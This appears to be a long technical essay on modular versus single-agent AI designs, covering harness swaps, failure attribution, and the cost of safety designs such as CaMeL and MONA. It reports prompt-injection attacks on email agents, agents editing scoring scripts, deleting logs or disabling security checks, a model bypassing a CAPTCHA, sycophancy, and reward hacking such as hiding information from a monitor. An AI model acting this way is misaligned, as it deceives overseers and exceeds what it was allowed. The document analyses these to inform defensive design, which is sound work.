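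Suppose a map shows $N$ towns joined by one-way roads, and someone wants to know whether they can drive from town $s$ to town $t$. A harness can find out by asking a model only very easy questions, each about whether a road runs directly from one town to another. It lists the towns it can reach directly from $s$, adds the towns it can reach directly from those, and continues until the list stops growing. If $t$ is on the list, the answer is yes. This takes at most $N^2$ questions, or a million for a map of 1,000 towns.

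Now suppose a single model has to answer the whole question from the map. The theorem compares what the model and the harness can do by using two classes of problems:

- TC0 contains the problems that a circuit of simple logic gates, including gates that take a majority vote, can solve with a fixed number of layers, however large the input. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Under standard assumptions, such a circuit can do anything that a transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size can.
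- NL contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with very little memory if it may guess at each step and always guesses right when a solution exists. "Very little" means that the memory grows only as the logarithm of the input's size.

The route question is among the hardest problems in NL, because a TC0 circuit that solved it could be adapted to solve every other problem in NL. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 doesn't contain all of NL, and Gai and colleagues assume this without proof. If it is true, no model of the kind described can answer the route question correctly for every map.

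Letting the model reason in a few written steps doesn't help. If the number of steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's size, the model could write so few different texts that a circuit could check them all in parallel with only two more layers. For an input of a million bits and an alphabet of two symbols, 20 steps allow $2^{20}$ texts, or about a million.

The theorem does not apply to a model that can write enough reasoning steps, because it can keep the list of towns in its own text and do the harness's work itself. Leading models now write many thousands of words before they answer, and an agent with a command line could solve the route problem by writing a short program. The theorem also concerns whether a model gets every possible map right as maps grow, so it is weak evidence of how often a real model will fail on ordinary maps.

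The theorem supports taking many steps and storing the results, which a single agent in a loop also does. It gives no reason to prefer a team with a planner and an executor. The harness in the proof is also a form of search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends, so the result doesn't conflict with the bitter lesson.

#### Teaching a model to imitate its harness

Gai and colleagues also tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on competition mathematics. In their harness, the model writes many solutions independently, combines them in groups, and keeps combining the results until one solution is left. With groups of four and three rounds of combining, this takes $64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85$ calls to the model.

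A single attempt by the model was right about 31% of the time, and the harness with 85 calls was right 43.6% of the time. The researchers then trained copies of the model to imitate the harness by writing out the entire process in one go. Their accuracy leveled off at about 36%, roughly two-fifths of the way from a single attempt to the harness. Adjusting more of the model's parameters in training added only 2.2 percentage points. But a model with 4 billion parameters, trained on the same records, passed the harness.

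Longer reasoning and simpler harnesses also narrowed the gap. In a test with 20-step arithmetic problems, models that had learned to write only a few of the steps did much worse than the harness, while models that wrote 19 or 20 matched it. When the harness used a very simple backtracking rule, a student model of the same size matched its accuracy on familiar kinds of problems but not on unfamiliar ones.

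People who expect integrated systems to win will find the 4-billion-parameter model's result the most important. A developer who can afford a somewhat larger model doesn't need the 85 calls, and larger models keep getting cheaper. Hu and colleagues' bug-fixing results suggested the same thing, since a newer model with a bare command line outperformed an older one in an elaborate harness.

Defenders of structure can call the comparison unfair because the larger student competed against a harness around a smaller model. Putting the same harness around the larger model might restore the lead. That would keep a structured system ahead at every size, but with much more computation per answer. Gai and colleagues didn't test this directly, but their QED-Nano results suggest that a harness around a strong model may need many more calls to be worthwhile. The larger student may also have already been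 better at mathematics, so its success doesn't prove that it learned what the harness does. The researchers also turned off the small model's thinking mode, which might have given it some of the same benefit as the harness.

#### A harness that a model did absorb

Other researchers have had more success. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, started with a Qwen model of 9 billion parameters and a plain command line, and used a search to build a specialized harness for each of three kinds of task. They then had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, use that harness as a guide while it reviewed each action the small model proposed. It corrected the bad ones before they ran, and the small model trained on the corrected records. This is the share of tasks each version completed:

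| Task | Plain model | Model with specialized harness | Trained model, harness removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Simulated apps | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Planning chemical syntheses | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

On average, the trained model did better without the harness than the original model did with it, and it used 27% to 86% fewer tokens. It did worse in chemistry, where the harness also supplied knowledge about reactions and a tool for checking molecules.

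The training method mattered a great deal. On the chemistry task, the small model started at 12% and stayed there after training on GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs, about half of which succeeded. Training on runs in which the reviewer knew the right answers raised its score only to 15%. Training on runs in which the stronger model used the specialized harness itself taught the small model to call tools it no longer had, and its score fell to 3%.

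These results don't contradict those of Gai and colleagues. The harnesses that the Qwen model absorbed mostly consisted of good habits, such as looking at a spreadsheet before editing it and checking it after saving. The model still worked in a loop with a command line, so it didn't have to compress many calls into one answer. Habits are probably the easiest kind of structure for a model to learn, and a search over many separate attempts is harder. The spreadsheet harness added only one percentage point to GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which suggests the strongest models already have most of these habits.

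### Readable roles after optimization

Optimization can preserve the readable roles that safety designs rely on. DSPy's prompts and the harnesses from Meta-Harness are ordinary text and code, and in *Code Evolution for Control* more searching produced a shorter program. Ngo expected systems that learn their own organization to become incomprehensible, but that is less likely when the search can change only the text and code around a frozen model.

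The greater danger is that the search may remove features that exist for oversight. Suppose a planner writes an explanation so that a person can approve its plan. The explanation uses tokens, and if the executor doesn't need it, it doesn't raise the score. A search that optimizes for accuracy and low token use will tend to remove it. Developers can prevent this by putting the explanation and the approval step outside the code that the search is allowed to edit.

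Shah and Kathrotia make a similar rule for permissions, grading code and logs, and there is evidence that it is necessary. Audits they cite found that self-improving agents often weakened tests or edited the scoring script when they had access, and that commercial coding agents could delete their own logs. In another study, a few poisoned training tasks made an agent write permanent rules into its harness that turned off security checks on later tasks. By contrast, the model in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* also learns to repair the part of the harness that does the evaluating.

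Trained orchestrators raise a different problem, because the roles don't exist until the system runs. In the agent swarms that *SwarmBench* (2026) defines, the orchestrator creates each subagent with a description of its role, a choice of model, a list of tools and its own context. *AOrchestra* (2026) uses a similar four-part specification. These specifications give supervisors a useful record, and ordinary code could reject any that grant a forbidden tool. But if an orchestrator creates a subagent for a single task and then discards it, nobody can test that subagent in advance, as Drexler proposed for AI services. A person could read every specification when there are five subagents, but probably not when there are 300.

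A role description may also stop matching what the subagent does. The orchestrator in *E³-Orch* has to give instructions that frozen executors can follow, which probably keeps its messages close to ordinary language. Moonshot's method begins with frozen subagents but later trains the parts jointly. The orchestrator and subagents could then adapt to each other and start using phrases in ways a human reader wouldn't guess. Ought's prediction about tuning a whole system to one score applies most directly to this joint training. I know of no published measurement of how far such messages drift, and the training records needed to measure it are mostly private.

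When training moves a harness's rules into the model, developers can no longer inspect those rules separately. One rule in the spreadsheet harness of Ye and colleagues protected cells that already had contents. As code, the rule could check every edit. After training, the model showed the same behavior in 24 of 26 test cases where it had previously depended on the harness. That 92% rate is good for a rule that only improves the work, but if a rule prevents harm, a developer would do better to keep the code as well, which adds little overhead even if the model almost never needs it.

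## Maintaining, updating and debugging modular systems

When a rule moves from a harness into a model's parameters, developers can no longer change it on its own. Software engineers value modules largely because they allow such isolated changes, regardless of their effect on benchmark scores. In the workflow that fixes the settings loader, for example, developers should be able to replace the model that finds suspect files, keep the rest, and test that step alone by giving it old bugs and checking whether it lists the right file. If a patch fails, they can read the saved outputs to find where things went wrong, and if the new model does worse, they can restore the old one.

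All of this assumes that a change inside one part does not affect the others as long as its output keeps the agreed form. That is often true in ordinary software. A programmer can replace a sorting routine with a faster one, and the rest of the program will behave as before, because a list of numbers has only one correct sorted order.

### Why learned parts leak through their interfaces

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued that machine learning breaks the assumption that developers can change and test one part of a system in isolation. They thought that learned systems build up technical debt, the future cost of a quick solution, in the connections between parts, where it is hard to detect. If a model combines several input signals and one of them shifts, the best weights for all the others may shift too, a principle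 they called "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Developers turn to machine learning when they can't write down the behavior they want, so they have no complete specification to test a part against.

Suppose the localization step scores each file from 0 to 100, and the repair step edits only files that score above 80. The developers chose 80 because the old model gave most files high scores. A better model that scores more conservatively gives the file that needs fixing a 70, so the repair step skips it. The system gets worse even though the new model's output has exactly the agreed format.

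Sculley and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call an improvement deadlock. Engineers train a second model to correct the first one's mistakes. When someone later improves the first model, the corrections no longer fit, and the whole system may do worse.

Voting among models has the same weakness. If three models are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If one is then replaced with a model that is right 92% of the time but errs only on cases where one of the others also errs, the majority is wrong on at least 8% of cases instead of 2.8%, although every model is at least as accurate as before.

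Some remedies are simple. Engineers can keep using a frozen version of a part until they have checked its replacement, and they can restrict access to the part's output so that no other team starts to depend on it without their knowledge. Frozen versions become outdated, though, and maintaining several at once costs money.

Language models have probably made some of these leaks smaller. A model that reads a message can usually handle different wording, whereas a classifier with fixed weights can't adjust to a shifted input. But developers now write prompts, tools and stopping rules around one model's behavior, which creates a new kind of dependency.

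### Swapping the model under an unchanged harness

The smallest modular agent has two parts, a model and a harness, and developers want to replace the model whenever a better one comes out. In October 2026 Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested how well this works. They paired five models with four harnesses that accept any model, and added two harnesses that AI companies built for their own models, Claude Code and Codex. Across three benchmarks this made 66 configurations. The table gives the share of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that each pairing solved:

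| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% |

Replacing Claude Opus 5 with GPT-6 Astra lowered the score by 8 points in OpenHands but raised it by 30 in PI. Li and colleagues counted one run per task and didn't measure how much scores vary between runs. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, but the gap between the two models changes by 24 tasks from one harness to the other, which luck is unlikely to explain.

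Much of the difference seems to come from small design choices. PI, a lean harness with four tools, has no default time limit for shell commands. GPT-6 Astra set its own limits on more than half of its shell commands in PI. On two of the benchmarks, 34 runs in PI ended stuck in a command that never returned. In one of these runs, Kimi K3 was moving a text box in an image and started an image editor in a way that left it waiting for input, so the run hung until the 40-minute deadline. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but a 300-second limit ended the command with an error. Kimi then found the cause and finished the whole task in 11 minutes.

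OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical failures. It ended 55 runs this way, 48 of them because Kimi kept sending an edit command without its required content.

These dependencies are not part of any declared interface. PI accepts commands from all five models, but it works best with one that sets its own time limits. A company's own harness is not a safe default either. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of the three benchmarks, but Codex was not the best for GPT-6 Astra on any of them. Cost also depended on the harness, with GPT-6 Astra costing $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved fewer tasks.

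Swapping a model takes one line of configuration, but developers then have to retest the whole system. The amount of testing grows quickly with the number of roles. Five candidate models for each of a planner, an executor and a checker make 125 combinations, and testing the planner alone won't show which combination works best.

A harness can also change behavior that matters for safety. On one task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. In PI, DeepSeek Harness and openJiuwen, it stopped and asked the user to solve the puzzle. PI and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there, and the model scored zero. openJiuwen twice sent a general message telling the model to continue, and the model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the puzzle and got full marks. This is a problem for Drexler's hope of testing components separately,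 because a developer who had tested this model in PI would have concluded that it hands such decisions back to people.

### Updating and withdrawing a single large model

A single large model has no separate parts that can become mismatched, but changes to its training can still interact. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more eager to please. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

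OpenAI usually tests many small training changes independently and then combines them. This update included changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, an example of the 2015 rule applying within a single network.

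The company's automated tests generally looked good, and so did a small user trial. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night, to limit the damage, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

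The quickest repair was a change to the system prompt, which supports keeping some behavior outside the parameters. The full rollback was also simple, because a whole model can be replaced as a unit. OpenAI had no quick way to remove only the effect of the thumbs-up signal while keeping the fresher data, because all the changes had adjusted the same parameters.

One withdrawn release can't show whether single models cause more trouble than modular systems do. A decomposed system that used the same model in every role would have received the bad update in every role at once, unless its developers had kept the old version.

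### Models with removable parts

Some researchers have tried to make the parameters themselves modular. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built FlexOlmo, a language model that owners of private data can contribute to without sharing the data. A developer can later remove any contribution without retraining.

FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, like the 2017 translation system that Drexler cited, with a router that picks a few expert subnetworks for each piece of text. Normally, developers train the router and all the experts together. Shi and colleagues did it in stages:

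1. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on public text.
2. For each private data set, they froze this public model and trained one new expert beside it, so that the expert learned to work with the public model.
3. During this training, each expert also learned a vector that represents the kind of text it handles.
4. They combined the experts and stacked their vectors to form the router, with no need for joint training.

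The frozen public model acts as a fixed interface. When Shi and colleagues trained the experts without it, the average score in one set of tests fell from 46.7 to 38.8.

They compared the result with ordinary joint training on 24 tasks, using public text and three simulated private data sets:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 |
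| Joint training, twice the computation, all the data | 51.5 |

Modularity did not lower the score at equal training computation, but the modular model scored 3.7 points below a model trained on all the data with twice the computation. In another test, adding math and code experts to a stronger base model gave an average score of 52.8, against 49.8 for a conventional model with the same training budget, but the modular model needed 2.5 times as much computation to run.

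As intended, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but changed its performance little on unrelated tasks. Shi and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep an expert trained on toxic text for research on detecting toxicity and switch it off in public products.

These experts correspond to data sets, though, not to roles that a person could follow. The router uses different combinations of them at different layers, so no one can directly tell which expert made a decision. A fault like GPT-4o's, which came from reward signals applied to a whole model, would probably not be confined to a single expert. Because every expert learned to work with the same public model, a developer who replaced that model would probably have to retrain them all. The experiments used small models, so the drawbacks of this design at the scale of the leading ones are unknown.

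### Finding the step that went wrong

Developers must find the faulty part of a modular system before they can replace it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected logs of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, 126 of them designed by an algorithm. Three experts marked the decisive error in each log, meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers.

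Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to language models. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. On logs from the one hand-designed system, the best step accuracy was under 9%.

Later methods do much better on the same failures. The second row gives a newer model the whole log at once, which was one of the original methods:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
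|---|---|---|
| Best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Whole log at once, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| *CoLFA*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| *DeFA*, GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) gave the models the correct answer to each task, while Zhang and colleagues averaged over tests with and without it. Still, better models explain only part of the improvement. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), three other recent models that read the whole log at once found the right step only 15% to 18% of the time.

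Most of the gain came from organizing the log around what agents passed to each other. Luo and colleagues start from the final answer and follow the hand-offs backward. Deng and colleagues map which steps used the results of which earlier steps. In one of their examples, a team of agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. A browsing agent retrieved a table that correctly placed *Demon Slayer* tenth, but a second agent replaced it with the eleventh-place film, so the team answered five instead of six. The hand-off shows that the browsing agent did its job. Recorded hand-offs make errors like this easier to trace, which supports using modules.

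Accuracy drops on longer runs. On 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, Luo and colleagues' method found the exact step 22% to 24% of the time and came within five steps 33% to 36% of the time.

#### Planted errors and natural ones

Some published scores are much higher, but they come from tests in which researchers planted the errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes a benchmark, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 failed runs, made by inserting one mistake into a successful run and keeping the cases that then failed. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple classifier that found the exact step in 90.9% of the text runs, but the same method reached only 27.1% on a set of natural failures. The natural runs were also several times longer and provided far fewer training examples, so the gap doesn't show how much planting the errors raised the score.

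Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found more direct evidence that planted errors leave detectable traces. In two of the benchmark's systems, a classifier that examined each step without the rest of the run found 95% to 100% of the planted errors. In one system, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error in 310 of 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on those runs scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps.

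Many failures may not have a decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied simulated customer service for airlines and shops. They replayed 596 failures and found only 66 in which an action had put the goal out of reach. In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing the job. The convention in those cases is to label the point where the agent stopped as the decisive step, so a rule that always picks the last step does well without using any other information from the run.

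None of these studies tests whether splitting a system makes its faults easier to find than in a single agent. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) offers some evidence that faults are easier to find in a single agent. It leaves single-agent runs out of its test on Who&When Pro because models already find nearly all the planted errors in them. However, both systems in which Xu and Gao's classifier did so well are single agents, so the errors in those runs may be easy to find mainly because of the giveaways.

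#### Model, instructions or tools

Developers often need to know which part to repair rather than which step failed. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026), a study of one financial research product, 13 of 20 failures were traced to the agent's written instructions, so a better model might not have fixed them. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), by contrast, about half of the failures of three leading models came from poor reasoning or mishandled data, which the paper attributes largely to the models. None of the 74 failures it examined involved tool use.

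*CARE* (2026) describes a way to find the cause of a customer-service agent's failure. Where possible, developers rerun the failed case and change only the model, only the instructions, or only the tools and harness. If they can't isolate a cause, they record it as unknown. This guards against training a model to work around a broken tool. The method makes good use of modularity, but a single agent with a harness has these parts too. Developers also have to repeat the reruns, because the finance agent's results drifted over seven identical runs.

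### When easier maintenance is worth a lower score

Suppose a company handles 1,000 tasks a day, and its modular system succeeds on 88% of them where a single agent would succeed on 90%. The modular system then fails on 20 more tasks a day, or 600 a month. Now suppose a bad update causes 30% of tasks to fail, or 300 a day. The modular system breaks even if it prevents two days of such failures every month. OpenAI took about four days to finish rolling back its GPT-4o update after fully releasing it, so saving two days on one incident is plausible. But a company that has such an incident once a year would be much better off with the single agent.

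The case for a modular system is stronger if a failure is expensive or if the company has to explain it to a customer or a regulator. It is also stronger if different teams or suppliers own different parts, as with FlexOlmo's private data, because then no one can train the whole system together. Otherwise, a single agent has many of the same advantages, since its developers can go back to an earlier model, edit its instructions and save a full log of its commands.

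The maintenance benefit of splitting the work also depends on who does the debugging. Short, readable messages between parts mostly help people, since few want to read 156 steps to find one mistake. An AI tool can read the whole log at little cost, and Luo and colleagues' method used about 11,000 tokens per failure with Claude Sonnet 5.5. If such tools become reliable, developers will mainly need complete logs and a way to restart a run from any point, and a single agent can provide both. The maintenance argument for splitting the work would then weaken as models improve, much like the performance argument.

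For now, these tools fail to identify the exact step that went wrong about half the time on fairly short runs, so a person still has to check their diagnoses when a wrong repair could do harm. Imperfect diagnoses are already useful when an automatic score can confirm the repair. Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a system that rewrites an agent's instructions, and its accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than without them.

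The engineering case for modularity is strongest for parts that contain no learned model, such as the refund limit or the rule on which files an executor may write to. Developers can test these checks separately with a few cases, and those tests remain valid when they swap the model. But replacing the planner may lower the quality of the patches, and developers can detect that only by testing the whole system.

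## What safety structure costs in measured performance

A rule about which files an executor may write to is easy to test, but it may block useful work. Researchers have studied this kind of lost performance in three designs structured for safety. CaMeL fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. MONA changes what developers reward during training. The third design, which many developers use, keeps a model's reasoning in language so that people or other models can monitor it.

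### How CaMeL handles an email

Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025 to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarize recent emails about Project X and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward a private message to an outside address. An ordinary agent reads the email in the same context it uses to decide what to do next, so it may follow that instruction.

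Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL divides the work between two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. For the Project X request, the division would work like this:

1. A planner model sees the user's request and the list of tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarized, and sends the summary to the manager.
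2. The interpreter runs the program and stores the emails in a variable, which the planner never sees.
3. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools, so the hostile email can spoil the summary but can't send anything.
4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Before it sends the summary, it checks that record against the developer's rules.

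The program has no line that forwards a message to a stranger, and an email cannot add one because the planner finishes writing the program before any component opens the email.

An attacker can still corrupt the data a plan uses. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a plan looks up Bob's email address in a channel's messages and sends him a note about a meeting. Someone who can post in the channel could plant a false address, and the plan would run as written but send the note to the wrong recipient. One of their sample rules would prevent this by forbidding direct messages to recipients taken from an untrusted source, but it would also block the user's legitimate request.

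### The cost of a fixed plan

AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, Slack and travel settings, along with attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapts it by dividing the tools in each setting among two to four specialized agents under an orchestrator. This barely changed the difficulty, as five models without CaMeL averaged 71.0% on the original tasks and 71.7% on the adapted ones.

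The table gives the share of ordinary tasks each model completed on the adapted benchmark, and the share of attacks that succeeded against it without CaMeL:

| Model | Tasks without CaMeL | Tasks with CaMeL in each agent | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% |
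| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% |

Fable 5 refused 52 tasks, perhaps because the setting resembles a security test, and its completion rates leave them out. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules about data, so the losses come from committing to a plan in advance.

Stronger models seem to lose less performance with CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the trend isn't strict. GPT-4.1 lost about 40 points and GPT-5.5 about 13. But on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost 5 points, GPT-4.1 lost 17 and Fable 5 lost 21. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 5 to 10 points.

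Most of the failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. In some runs, a worker couldn't get data for the requested machine or dates, so it returned data for nearby ones. The orchestrator had written its program before that reply arrived, so the program continued with the wrong data. CaMeL also needs documentation of what every tool returns, because the planner must write code to handle results it will never see.

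Performance fell further in other tests. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks on AgentDojo but finished only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw's own design, which lets the model see each result before choosing the next step, finished 59 tasks with a low rate of successful attacks.

The measured benefit of CaMeL also shrinks with stronger models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without it, so judging by this benchmark alone, a developer who used CaMeL would give up 13 points with no gain in security. But these attacks didn't adapt to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adjust their methods succeeded against every leading model they tried. CaMeL's guarantee about the plan doesn't depend on anyone having anticipated the attack.

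#### When protected agents work together

Giving each agent its own CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. In all the remaining successful attacks, one agent retrieved hostile text, and the orchestrator pasted it into its instructions to another agent, whose planner treated those instructions as coming from the user. Testing each AI service separately, as Drexler proposed, would have missed this problem because every agent was secure by itself.

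Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the vulnerability by having agents pass instructions and data through separate channels and making the interpreter block any mixing of the two. No attack succeeded after that. The change lowered GPT-4.1's score on the adapted AgentDojo by another 13 points and GPT-5.5's by another 7, but it didn't lower Fable 5's score on the tasks that model didn't refuse.

#### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

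Fixing a plan in advance should be hardest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, since they normally check it before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote a program of questions for the quarantined model, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, with a prepared response to each answer. These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that never ran.

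Without CaMeL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the benchmark's automatically graded tasks. With CaMeL, it completed 28% of those on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts, though reaching 57% in practice requires someone to tell which attempt worked. The small open model UI-TARS lost much less. It completed 60 tasks by itself, and with CaMeL it completed 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three.

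The small model did well because a separate, stronger model wrote the plans. On the same 60 tasks, UI-TARS, Claude and a third screen-reading model scored within 3.3 points of one another under CaMeL. Foerster and colleagues therefore expect the design to improve as planners do. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, while a similar design that calls the planner again at every step used 29.6 times as many.

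### Rules about what data may do

By the earlier argument about safety constraints, rules about data should reduce measured performance less than a fixed plan does, because a fixed plan limits how an agent works, while the rules limit only what it may do with what it reads.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft tested rules like these on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Their software labels data as trusted or untrusted. Once an ordinary agent has read something untrusted, the rules block most consequential actions. The agent's task completion fell from 84% to 42% on average across the four settings, and from 98.8% to 37.5% on banking tasks.

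FIDES recovers some of the lost performance by hiding untrusted data from the planner. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check the latest emails for a meeting request and add any it finds to the calendar. A quarantined model checks the emails, and the planner sees only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them. A yes or no can't carry an attacker's instructions, though it can still be wrong.

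With the rules on for both agents, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, 8 percentage points more than the ordinary agent. Its lead grew to 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. But a better model can't recover all of the lost performance. Costa and colleagues classify about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks as requiring the agent to see the data to know what to do next.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tested an agent that follows a fixed plan, with and without added rules about data. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks with the plan alone and 29.0% with the rules added, while successful attacks fell to zero. On a version in which later requests depend on earlier ones, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Completion fell mainly because many legitimate tasks require acting on information from outside. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, the account number has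 to come from the invoice, which an attacker could have written. A smarter planner can't change where the number came from. A person could confirm the account, but that would add a delay.

The performance loss depends heavily on how developers write the rules. *APPA* (2026) lets an agent inspect suspicious data in a separate branch of its work, so that the data doesn't taint everything that follows. It kept 64.2% to 91% of tasks working, and no attacks succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. These figures aren't comparable with the AgentDojo results because the tasks were different.

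A much simpler rule comes with a machine-checked proof. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that it is enough to permanently withdraw the tools an injected instruction could misuse as soon as the agent first reads untrusted data. The proof covers every possible behavior of the model, but it assumes the attack consists of one tool call on a schedule fixed in advance. If the email tool is among those withdrawn, an agent that decides its steps as it goes could read the Project X emails and then be unable to send the summary.

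Developers can also save work by checking the rules before a plan runs. CaMeL checks them when the program reaches each action, so a plan may fail at its last step after using many model calls. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan first. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, the researchers' software finds the path through the plan that skips the approval and reports it to the planner, which can add the missing step. Girrens and Wang give the planner no such feedback, because the planner could use it to revise an unsafe plan bit by bit until it passed.

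### MONA rewards approval instead of outcomes

Reinforcement learning can lead to reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want. The risk grows when the system can take several steps, because an early step can make it easier to cheat on a later one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) changes the training so that it doesn't encourage such multi-step plans, even when nobody can recognize them.

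In ordinary training, the system gets credit for an action at step $i$ according to all the rewards from then until the last step $T$. Leaving out the usual discount for later rewards, that credit is

$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

Under MONA, the credit is only

$$r_i + A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens next. The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

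Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small environments. In one, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass, so its measured reward rose but its code did badly on hidden tests. With MONA and the same feedback, it got a lower measured reward but wrote better code. In a second environment, ordinary training taught a model to hide information from a monitor, and MONA didn't.

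The third environment was a grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point, each move costs 0.01, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. The intended solution earns 0.90 if it takes 10 moves. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in, which earns 1.70 if it takes 30 moves. An agent trained to consider many future steps learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. The less accurate the overseer's judgments were, the further ahead the agent had to optimize to complete the task at all.

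#### What MONA gives up

In 2016 AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say a MONA agent would probably never learn such a move because no overseer would have approved it. Sutton wants learning to find good ideas that people haven't had, but MONA loses the ones that people also can't recognize as good in advance.

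The MONA experiments don't measure how much performance the method would lose with a sound reward. The reward was faulty by design in all three environments, so MONA could improve real performance just by preventing cheating. When the final result is easy to check reliably, as with a computer-checked proof, training on outcomes works better, and relying on approval might only limit the system.

The loss in measured performance will probably grow as AI systems overtake their overseers, because overseers will then reject more of the best strategies. Developers could spend more on the approvals, for instance by commissioning a research team or running a prediction market. But traders might correctly predict that a plan will earn a high reward without anyone noticing that the plan is a cheat. Cheating also returned when Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and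 based the approval on the outcome.

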